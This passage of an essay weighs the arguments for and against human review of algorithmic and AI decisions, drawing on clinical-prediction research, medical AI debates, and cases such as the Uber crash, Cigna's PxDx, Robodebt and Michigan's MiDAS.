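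Huq also argues that appeals add little when the law limits a decision to a fixed list of facts. If eligibility depends only on income and family size, a sympathetic story can't change the answer. But the recorded income may still be wrong. Taylor needed a false result corrected, rather than an exception to the rules.

He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that does not rely on flawed data and meets common industry standards of performance. He also wants the tool to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. Courts could enforce this right, but people would contest decisions mainly by challenging the whole system. That would help if a background check confused thousands of records, but it might not get Taylor a home while the experts carried out their audit. She also needs an appeal, and auditors could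 use the errors that appeals uncover to decide where to look.

The argument that people should be able to contest decisions holds even if the machine makes fewer errors than a person, because a very accurate system still makes some mistakes. This argument supports an explanation and an appeal to someone who can change the result, but it doesn't require a person to decide every case first.

### The American Medical Association's version

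The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026 that draws on several of these arguments. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists five "enduring responsibilities" of doctors:

- preserving trust through human connection
- exercising and promoting clinical judgment
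- leading changes in medical practice
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession, including by training new doctors

The AMA's case for clinical judgment combines accuracy with responsibility. In its view, doctors weigh the evidence against each patient's circumstances and preferences, and provide "accountability that technology alone cannot". The AMA's emphasis on empathy and shared decisions is close to the respect argument. Its framework includes almost nothing on contesting decisions, since doctors should step in when technology fails a patient but patients get no right to challenge a decision themselves.

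A planning session in May aimed to define doctors' "non-delegable" responsibilities, according to the agenda from the Digital Medicine Society (2026). The published framework is more flexible. Its stated aim is not to preserve every task doctors perform, and it allows technology to take on some of the work.

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that "physicians have to be in the loop". He asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues had argued in an article that keeping doctors involved may lead to worse care, and Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

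The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in whether their involvement is required. Its framework cites no studies comparing patients' outcomes with and without a doctor's involvement. The framework is more useful as a statement of what doctors should be responsible for than as evidence that a doctor should approve every output.

### What people want when a machine judges them

Studies disagree about whether people find algorithms less fair. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, found mixed results across 14 studies that directly compared human and algorithmic decisions. In one study of university admissions, people thought the algorithm was fairer. In several others, including in criminal justice, they thought humans were fairer. In the laboratory study *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), many participants found algorithmic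 decisions undignified or odd, and one objected that there was "no sense of negotiation".

People might dislike algorithms because they expect them to make more mistakes than humans. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this by telling participants each hiring system's error rate. They asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices, each between two systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what safeguards they offered, and whether they wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

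| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides with AI help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Having a human decide mattered about as much as a large cut in errors. If the effects are additive, offering both an appeal and an explanation would matter about as much as having a human decide.

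Respondents didn't value appeals more when the system made more mistakes, as we would expect if they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes. This fits the respect argument, but there are other explanations. Respondents may have doubted that appeals would work in a bad system, and Wang and colleagues didn't tell them how well the appeals worked. The choices were also hypothetical, and the safeguards appeared to cost nothing.

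Earlier studies that Wang and colleagues cite suggest that the kind of human involvement matters. In a loan experiment, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found that people valued explanations and the ability to contest a decision, but that adding a human supervisor did not change how fair they thought the decision was. Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

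People can also value human involvement even when it is limited. In one version of the hiring system, the AI screened applicants first and a person chose among those who passed, so nobody looked at the applications it rejected. Job seekers liked this only 3 points less than a system in which the AI made suggestions and a person decided, and the gap didn't grow as wrongful rejections became more common. Older research that Wang and colleagues cite found that people see a decision as fairer when they can give their views, even if it is too late to affect the result. An agency could therefore make its decisions seem fairer by adding a hearing that has no effect on them.

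## The case for letting the more accurate decider decide

Others think the decision should go to whichever makes fewer errors, the person or the machine. This view is much older than modern AI. Sociologists and psychologists began comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas almost a century ago.

### From parole tables to 136 studies

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each one, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and previous offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and that they left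 many cases undecided.

A 1941 study by Wittman, which Grove and Meehl also describe, found a larger gap. A 30-item scale and a team of psychiatrists each predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Most of the items on the scale were themselves clinical judgements about the patient, so the staff evidently noticed useful things, but the scale combined those observations better than the psychiatrists did.

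The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head, while in statistical (or "mechanical") prediction, a fixed rule combines it. The rule did at least as well as the expert in every study. Meehl had originally counted one study as favoring the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.

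In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier summary of the same research, Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies that favoured mechanical prediction, 64 that were roughly equal and 8 that favoured the clinician. They counted a study as favouring one method only if its lead was about as large as 60% accuracy against 50%.

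The eight exceptions had no obvious features in common, and the clinicians' training and experience made little difference. The clinicians had more information than the rule in most of the studies and never had less. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies in mental health, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than clinicians.

Humans and rules tied on accuracy in nearly half of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl prefer the rule in these cases because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But someone who thinks people are owed a human decision could choose the human in these cases without losing accuracy.

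These studies also compare a person alone with a rule alone. They are good evidence against unaided human decisions, but they don't test a person who sees the rule's answer and may override it.

### Why simple rules win

A rule gives each fact the same weight every time, while a person may take a poor school record seriously in one case and barely notice it in the next. This random variation makes the person's predictions less accurate, even when they have the same information as the rule. Suppose a rule's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, where 1 would be perfect. A counsellor uses the same weights on average but varies them at random, so that the counsellor's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the rule's. The counsellor's predictions then have a correlation of only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, with the outcome.

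More information doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test scores, personality results and an eight-page form. An equation predicted the grades using only an aptitude score and high school grades. It was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

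Fatigue doesn't affect rules either, and fitting them requires feedback. A researcher takes past cases with known outcomes and chooses the weights that would have predicted those outcomes best. Clinical experience, which Grove and Meehl call a "prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence", provides less reliable feedback. A clinician may never learn what happened to a patient, and probably remembers the striking cases best.

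Consistency seems to matter most of these advantages. Burgess didn't fit any weights, and Grove and Meehl cite work in which equal or even randomly scrambled weights did remarkably well, though carefully fitted weights still gave the best results in their review.

A rule developed in one clinic may do worse in another. Grove and Meehl reply that a rule with a 20% advantage elsewhere could lose half of it and still be ahead. They add that a clinic can check by tallying the rule's hits and misses, which few clinicians do for their own judgments.

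### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for exceptions. In the best-known example from his 1954 book, an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would disregard the equation.

This is the strongest argument for letting a person override a machine, and it fits Catherine Taylor's case, in which a person found out that a background check was wrong. But Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so more of their changes are wrong than right.

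Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 contain a real broken leg that makes the formula wrong. An expert spots all 10 but also treats 60 ordinary cases as exceptions. If the formula is right in 80% of those 60, overriding it makes 48 right answers wrong and fixes 12 wrong ones. In total, the expert fixes 22 errors and creates 48. With these figures, the overrides would do more harm than good once the expert treated more than 16 ordinary cases as exceptions.

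Experts can easily find mistaken reasons to override a formula because almost every case has some unusual detail. An applicant's confidence in an interview can seem like a decisive reason to override the formula while having little to do with how they will perform. Experts also get little chance to learn from these mistakes. If an admissions committee rejects someone the formula favoured, it never finds out how that student would have done.

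Unlike most hunches, Meehl's broken leg is a fact that anyone can verify, that almost settles the question, and that the equation left out. An agency could allow overrides only for facts like that and record the reason each time. If the same reason kept coming up, the agency could add the fact to the formula, much as Grove and Meehl suggest. Current AI systems can also read free text, so they can take account of a broken leg if someone has written it down, and the reviewer is needed mainly for facts missing from the file.

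Some clinicians object that statistics describe groups, whereas each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl answer with a game of Russian roulette. One revolver has one bullet in six chambers and the other has five. A prisoner who has to play once would choose the first, even though this is a single case rather than a group. They admit that it can be hard to decide which group's statistics to use, because each patient belongs to many groups with different probabilities.

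Other clinicians say that there is no conflict because they use both methods, but the two methods can disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the committee predicts that they will fail, the school still has to admit or reject them.

### The argument from noise

*Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, makes a more general version of the argument from consistency. According to a review of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, mood or even the weather can affect the sentence a judge gives.

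Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms eliminate noise in government agencies' decisions, and so both reduce errors and prevent unequal treatment. If two families have identical claims and only one gets the benefit because different officials read their files, that is unfair even if nobody can say which official was right.

Removing noise can also make up for a good deal of bias. Suppose an official's risk estimates have a bias of 2 points and noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average squared error is 4 + 25, or 29. An algorithm with no noise and a bias of 4 points has an average squared error of 16, so it is more accurate despite being twice as biased. With a bias of 6 points, its error would be 36, and the official would be more accurate.

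That calculation doesn't show who bears the errors. If all of the algorithm's bias falls on one group, that group could be worse off even as the average improves. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination through their data or what they are designed to predict. For example, a tool that predicts arrests may overstate the risk from people who live where police make the most arrests. He still thinks well-built algorithms hold great promise for reducing discrimination.

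His favourite evidence comes from bail. The Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) reports an estimate that the strictest judges could have prevented as much crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people, if they had chosen the riskiest defendants. The essay's explanation is that the algorithm is less biased than judges and "not at all noisy". (The estimate requires assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released.)

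A fixed formula is "not at all noisy," but a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs or when someone rewords it. An agency could reduce this variation by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, though some may remain.

### The 2026 JAMA article

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla brought the argument to modern medicine in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA, they argue that generative AI already equals or outperforms licensed doctors at five "cognitive" tasks:

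- drawing out the relevant information from patients
- listing the diagnoses that could explain a patient's symptoms
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills by relying on it. They also go further than Meehl's original comparison, claiming that when AI is consistently better than doctors, a doctor who checks its work is likely to make the results worse. They rely mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on combinations of people and AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they partly blame *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. They say that about 75% of studies on the topic find this tendency and that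 it is strongest among highly trained experts.

Emanuel gave a simpler explanation in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026). He said that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor's correction is more likely to be a mistake than to fix one. By the earlier calculation, a reviewer would add errors overall unless they were at least 999 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a right one. A reviewer who almost never intervenes could meet that standard, but a doctor who acts on hunches won't.

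The article's comparison with chess gives its claim only limited support. According to Medical Economics, an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 AI alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers. If teams were still ahead for part of that time, people were improving on the machines' play even after the machines had become better players than they were. Medicine could go through a similar period.

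Doctors might also get better at working with AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that recent results contradict the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, that a person and a computer together outperform either alone, but adds that many participants in those studies had never used advanced generative AI. Training would help if participants failed to recognise good advice, though probably less if the AI left few errors for them to find.

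### How good the article's evidence is

The article forecasts that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. One or two workflows would be enough to make this true, so the claim is much weaker than the title suggests.

The article acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Emanuel told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical situations, which he blamed on the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. The cardiologist Eric Topol responded that the claim that AI outperforms doctors "remains unproven". In some studies, doctors did as well as AI or better, for example with patients who had atypical features. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

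According to epocrates, the paper also dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is partly justified, even though newer models have also replaced the ones in the favourable studies. If an old model beats doctors on a fair test, a better one should too, but if the old model loses, a better one might still win. The weak point is that simulated cases may not be a fair test, whichever model is used.

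Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Neal Khosla has written that Curai's founding mission was to prove that AI could outperform people at the core cognitive work of medicine. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked JAMA for publishing their work. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. Doctors have an interest in the opposite conclusion. The authors' conflict still matters, particularly when so much depends on which studies they chose to discount.

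### Better tasks and better care

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician objects that the article's evidence measures the wrong thing. Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether doctors order the recommended test, and some of these turned out to have little effect on patients' health. Ranji thinks studies of AI may repeat the mistake, and mentions a trial in Kenya in which AI support improved doctors' records but not the rate of treatment failure. He wants real-world comparisons that measure patients' health, safety and experience.

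Emanuel and his co-authors can answer that the Kenyan trial tested doctors with AI, so it can't show how AI would do alone. They can also point to a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. These patients took a median of no more than 15 days to reach their best dose, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Time to the best dose is closer to a health outcome than a score on a written case is. But the trial involved one narrow task, and Ranji's objection applies to most of the other evidence.

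This problem applies especially to studies that score whether treatment was "guideline-concordant." A doctor who departs from a guideline because of something unusual about the patient may be right to do so, but such a study would count the departure as an error. It also wouldn't count an error when an AI followed the guideline but shouldn't have.

The physician Robert Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it a well-chosen set of facts. He doubts that patients can supply those facts, because they usually don't know which ones matter. He also says that doctors do more than diagnose and choose treatments, and compares them to hotel doormen. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover later that he also helped guests and kept an eye on the street.

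In a reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and then recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of doctors who had access to them. Because the AI gathered the facts itself, its advantage didn't depend on a doctor choosing them. This is a good answer to the point about gathering information, though the study compared recommendations, not patients' later health. To the point about the doorman, they reply that keeping a doctor who makes the decisions worse might cause deaths, which keeping a doorman doesn't.

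Prasad also suggests separating the job of comforting patients from the job of making medical decisions. Patients will always need human contact, he says, but much of it needn't come from a specialist. A patient might do better with AI and a kind local nurse who visits at home than with an oncologist in a distant clinic. This would preserve much of what Wachter values without letting anyone override the AI.

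The argument for deferring to the more accurate decider works less well for choices that depend on what the patient wants. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports the view of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome must stay with clinicians however accurate AI becomes. The choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one has no single correct answer, so an AI can't be more accurate about it. But that doesn't mean the doctor should make the final decision, since the patient could make it with an AI's help.

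### Earning a place in the decision

On this view, a person should take part in a decision only if they improve it. A hospital would compare the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer on the same kind of cases, weight each error by the harm it does, and keep the reviewer only if total harm fell. The result could differ between tasks. Radiologists would keep their role for now, by the article's own account, while doctors who adjust insulin doses might lose theirs.

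Legal scholars who favour algorithms in government tend to put the burden of proof on the algorithm. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, tell officials to ask whether a digital system would bring "demonstrable improvements over the status quo". The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) reports that Sunstein recommends ordinary cost-benefit tests. These approaches and the practical rule should lead to much the same decisions when there is good evidence. When there isn't, Coglianese and Lai would keep the existing human process, while a strict version of the rule would remove the reviewer. The choice between them matters a great deal because so few of the medical studies involve real patients.

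The evidence also becomes harder to collect as machines improve. If an AI makes one error in 1,000 cases, a hospital needs about 100,000 cases to see how its reviewers handle 100 errors. A hospital with an AI as accurate as the one Emanuel describes may have to decide whether to keep its reviewers long before it has seen that many cases.

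## The case that human review protects the system and not the person

People who want decisions made by whichever is more accurate, the human or the machine, treat weak human review as a reason to remove the reviewer. Other critics accept much of the same evidence but distrust the machine. They argue that requiring review makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, and that the reviewer then takes the blame when the system fails.

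### Green's survey of 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and sorted them by what they emphasise. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American tools that score criminal defendants or reports of child neglect.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
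|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | A token human step avoids the rule, and most high-stakes government systems already include a person |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People tend to override the wrong outputs |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Power to override, explanations and warnings about over-reliance don't reliably improve decisions |

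Green first claims that people can't do the job these policies give them. He cites research in which London police judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff. Green argues that asking the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes gives them a harder job than the one they had before.

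He mentions one exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of a scoring tool's errors. This exception deserves some weight because it involved real staff and real cases, whereas several of the experiments Green relies on used members of the public. (He also cites field evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants.)

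His second claim is that review requirements make matters worse, because officials who expect a reviewer to catch errors stop asking whether they should use the system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but it let judges consider the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

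Green replies that a score is useless unless it can change sentences, and that if it can, all of the court's worries return. The court could answer that a score might tip a close case without deciding it alone. But judges would then need to know which scores to distrust, and they can't learn that from a general list of warnings.

Green also describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Suppose such a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 40 are right, and officers reject 95% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. They would remove 912 errors but still pursue 48 wrong people and only 40 right ones. That is much better than letting the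 software order arrests, but the realistic alternative was for detectives to work without it.

### Green's replacement

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would move the main check from the individual case to the decision to adopt the system. He doesn't want governments to drop human review and let algorithms run alone.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions. Some uses would cross a "red line". Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, however accurate it became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

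Green would rely mainly on the algorithm when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, and he warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. He would leave the decision to people when it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In the mixed cases, people would decide alone unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm helped them.

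An agency that wanted people to oversee the algorithm would also have to show that they can. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who would use the system, and monitoring overrides after launch. He found no policy that required such tests before launch.

Finally, the agency would have to publish its justification and win approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must report on how they plan to use it, discuss the report at a public meeting and get the city council's permission.

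For routine predictions, Green's test would often lead to the same result as the rule that reviewers should be kept only if they improve the decisions. The main difference is that Green would also require the use of the algorithm to be justified.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the shift of blame that Green describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

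One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room didn't directly show the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

She makes a similar point about Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors froze and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure.

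Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, Therac-25 radiation machines gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took most of the criticism. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and that investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public.

Her most recent major example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A test car running Uber's self-driving software hit Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Behind the wheel was Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed. Within days, Tempe's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and left open the possibility of charges against Vasquez.

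The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It relied on Vasquez to intervene, but she was looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down 23 times in about three minutes. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

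The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. So Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition suggests, and some of the blame was fair. But Uber had made a lapse more likely and more dangerous. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown drivers looking away. It also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

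Better review, a better system or no test on public roads could each have saved Herzberg. Automatic braking looks more dependable than a lone driver, whose attention can fade on a familiar route. Vasquez had driven this one 73 times. After the crash, Uber improved both the system and the review by keeping Volvo's braking on, bringing back the second operator and monitoring drivers' attention in real time. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, NHPR reports.

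### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Vasquez had a job and the means to do it, but doctors at the American health insurer Cigna seem to have had little to do except sign.

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx. The software checks each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna will pay for with each condition. If the claim doesn't match the list, a company doctor signs the denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to "click and submit" 50 at a time. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said it had created the system to speed up payments, and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

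One of those claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim, deciding that the test was not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor agreed because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. He took the case to an independent reviewer, who reversed the denial seven months after the test.

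We can't tell from the published figures how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A simple matching rule might be right most of the time, and signing a correct denial quickly isn't an error. ProPublica later reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older people, won about 80% of their appeals against refusals to approve treatment in advance. That is only a hint about the PxDx denials, because the claims were different and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If people had appealed 5% of the 300,000 denials and won 80% of those appeals, Cigna would have reversed 12,000 denials and let 288,000 stand, whether or not they were correct.

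Proper review might have prevented most of these denials because it would have cost too much. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a doctor had had to open each file, the review would probably have cost more than it saved. Nominal review let Cigna use the system this way, as Green would expect, but a strictly enforced review requirement might have stopped it.

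In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) argues that a company with enough people to review every decision faithfully wouldn't need automation. That goes too far as a general rule, because checking an answer can take much less time than working it out. But it fits PxDx, whose creator said that reviewing each denial would mean hiring many more doctors.

Customers have sued Cigna, arguing in part that their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the algorithm. The judge disagreed that the plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The ruling let part of the case proceed but didn't decide whether the customers'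 allegations were true. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in the federal court for the Eastern District of California.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that gave each childcare benefit application a risk score, and staff manually checked the highest-scoring ones. The model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff received no explanation of the scores. An official who knew only that an application had a high risk score might easily mistake a missing document for fraud.

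Explanations could have helped, since an official who saw that nationality had raised a score might have objected. A model that didn't use nationality would have been better still. But neither would have changed what happened after an official found a mistake in a parent's claim. Parents who couldn't prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised lawmakers, ministers, the tax authority and the courts, which had upheld this harsh approach for years.

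Removing the model wouldn't have been enough either. In one case, officials investigating a childminding agency stopped the benefits of more than 200 families connected to it. These families mainly needed a fairer repayment rule, and officials could still have ruined them by carefully following the existing rule.

### Michigan and Robodebt

Michigan provides a rough comparison between fully automated decisions and those in which a person took some part. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud in benefit claims. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. According to Robert Charette's 2018 account in IEEE Spectrum, about 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings that MiDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the roughly 22,600 that involved some human interaction.

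If the two groups had contained similar cases, human involvement would have cut the error rate by almost half. But the agency didn't assign cases at random, and staff may have handled those with stronger evidence. An error rate of 44% is also still far too high for accusations of fraud, and it amounts to nearly 10,000 false findings that agency staff had helped to make.

People who sued over MiDAS described two basic flaws. The software could spread a person's earnings evenly over several months, so that someone who worked for a few weeks and then claimed benefits seemed to have claimed them while working. It also sent questions to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated their silence as a sign of fraud. A better system would have used weekly pay records and wouldn't have inferred fraud from silence. A reviewer could have caught many of these errors by calling the employer,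 but not by rereading the software's calculation.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with earnings on a much larger scale. From 2015 the government compared people's annual income in tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks while on benefits. If they didn't provide payslips or similar evidence, the system often spread the annual figure evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks. The system would then claim back benefits that the person had correctly received while out of work.

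Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for records. The new scheme removed most of this checking and left recipients to prove the computer wrong. It also let the government pursue up to 20,000 discrepancies a week, about the number it had previously handled in a year. A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

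Restoring the human checks would probably have prevented much of this, because a payslip shows when someone earned the money. But a reviewer who only confirmed that the computer had averaged the income correctly would have approved an unlawful debt every time. Reviewers needed permission to look for new facts and question the method. A lawful system could have automated part of this work by requesting pay records from employers. Without any automated system, the government would have kept checking far fewer people.

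### Whether a weak safeguard is better than none

Defenders of human review can reply that catching some errors is better than catching none, and point to Allegheny County or to Michigan's lower error rate when staff took part. This is right for a system that an agency will use anyway, as long as reviewers correct more harm than they cause. Governments can also adopt a bad system without promising human review, as with Robodebt, where the government cut human checking to expand the scheme.

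Green's answer depends on review changing which systems agencies adopt or how widely they use them. Suppose an agency's system decides 1,000 cases and makes 100 errors, while staff decide another 1,000 and make 40. The agency then adds a reviewer who removes a fifth of the system's errors and creates none. If nothing else changes, total errors fall from 140 to 120. But if the agency, reassured by having a reviewer, uses the system for all 2,000 cases, total errors rise to 160, which is 20 more than without review. If staff would have made 80 errors instead of 40, the same two changes would reduce the total from 180 to 160.

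Green gives several examples of officials who defended a system by pointing to human discretion, but he doesn't measure how many systems agencies would have abandoned without that defence. This is the weakest part of his case, because the harm he describes depends on agencies keeping systems they would otherwise have abandoned. Wilson and colleagues identify one way a law could directly give companies a reason to claim that a person was involved. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role.

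### When approval becomes a formality

The replacement Green proposes could fail in much the same way as the reviewer. The agency would write its own justification, and the councillors or members of the public checking it would have less time and knowledge than its writers. A busy council could approve these justifications as routinely as Cigna's doctors signed denials.

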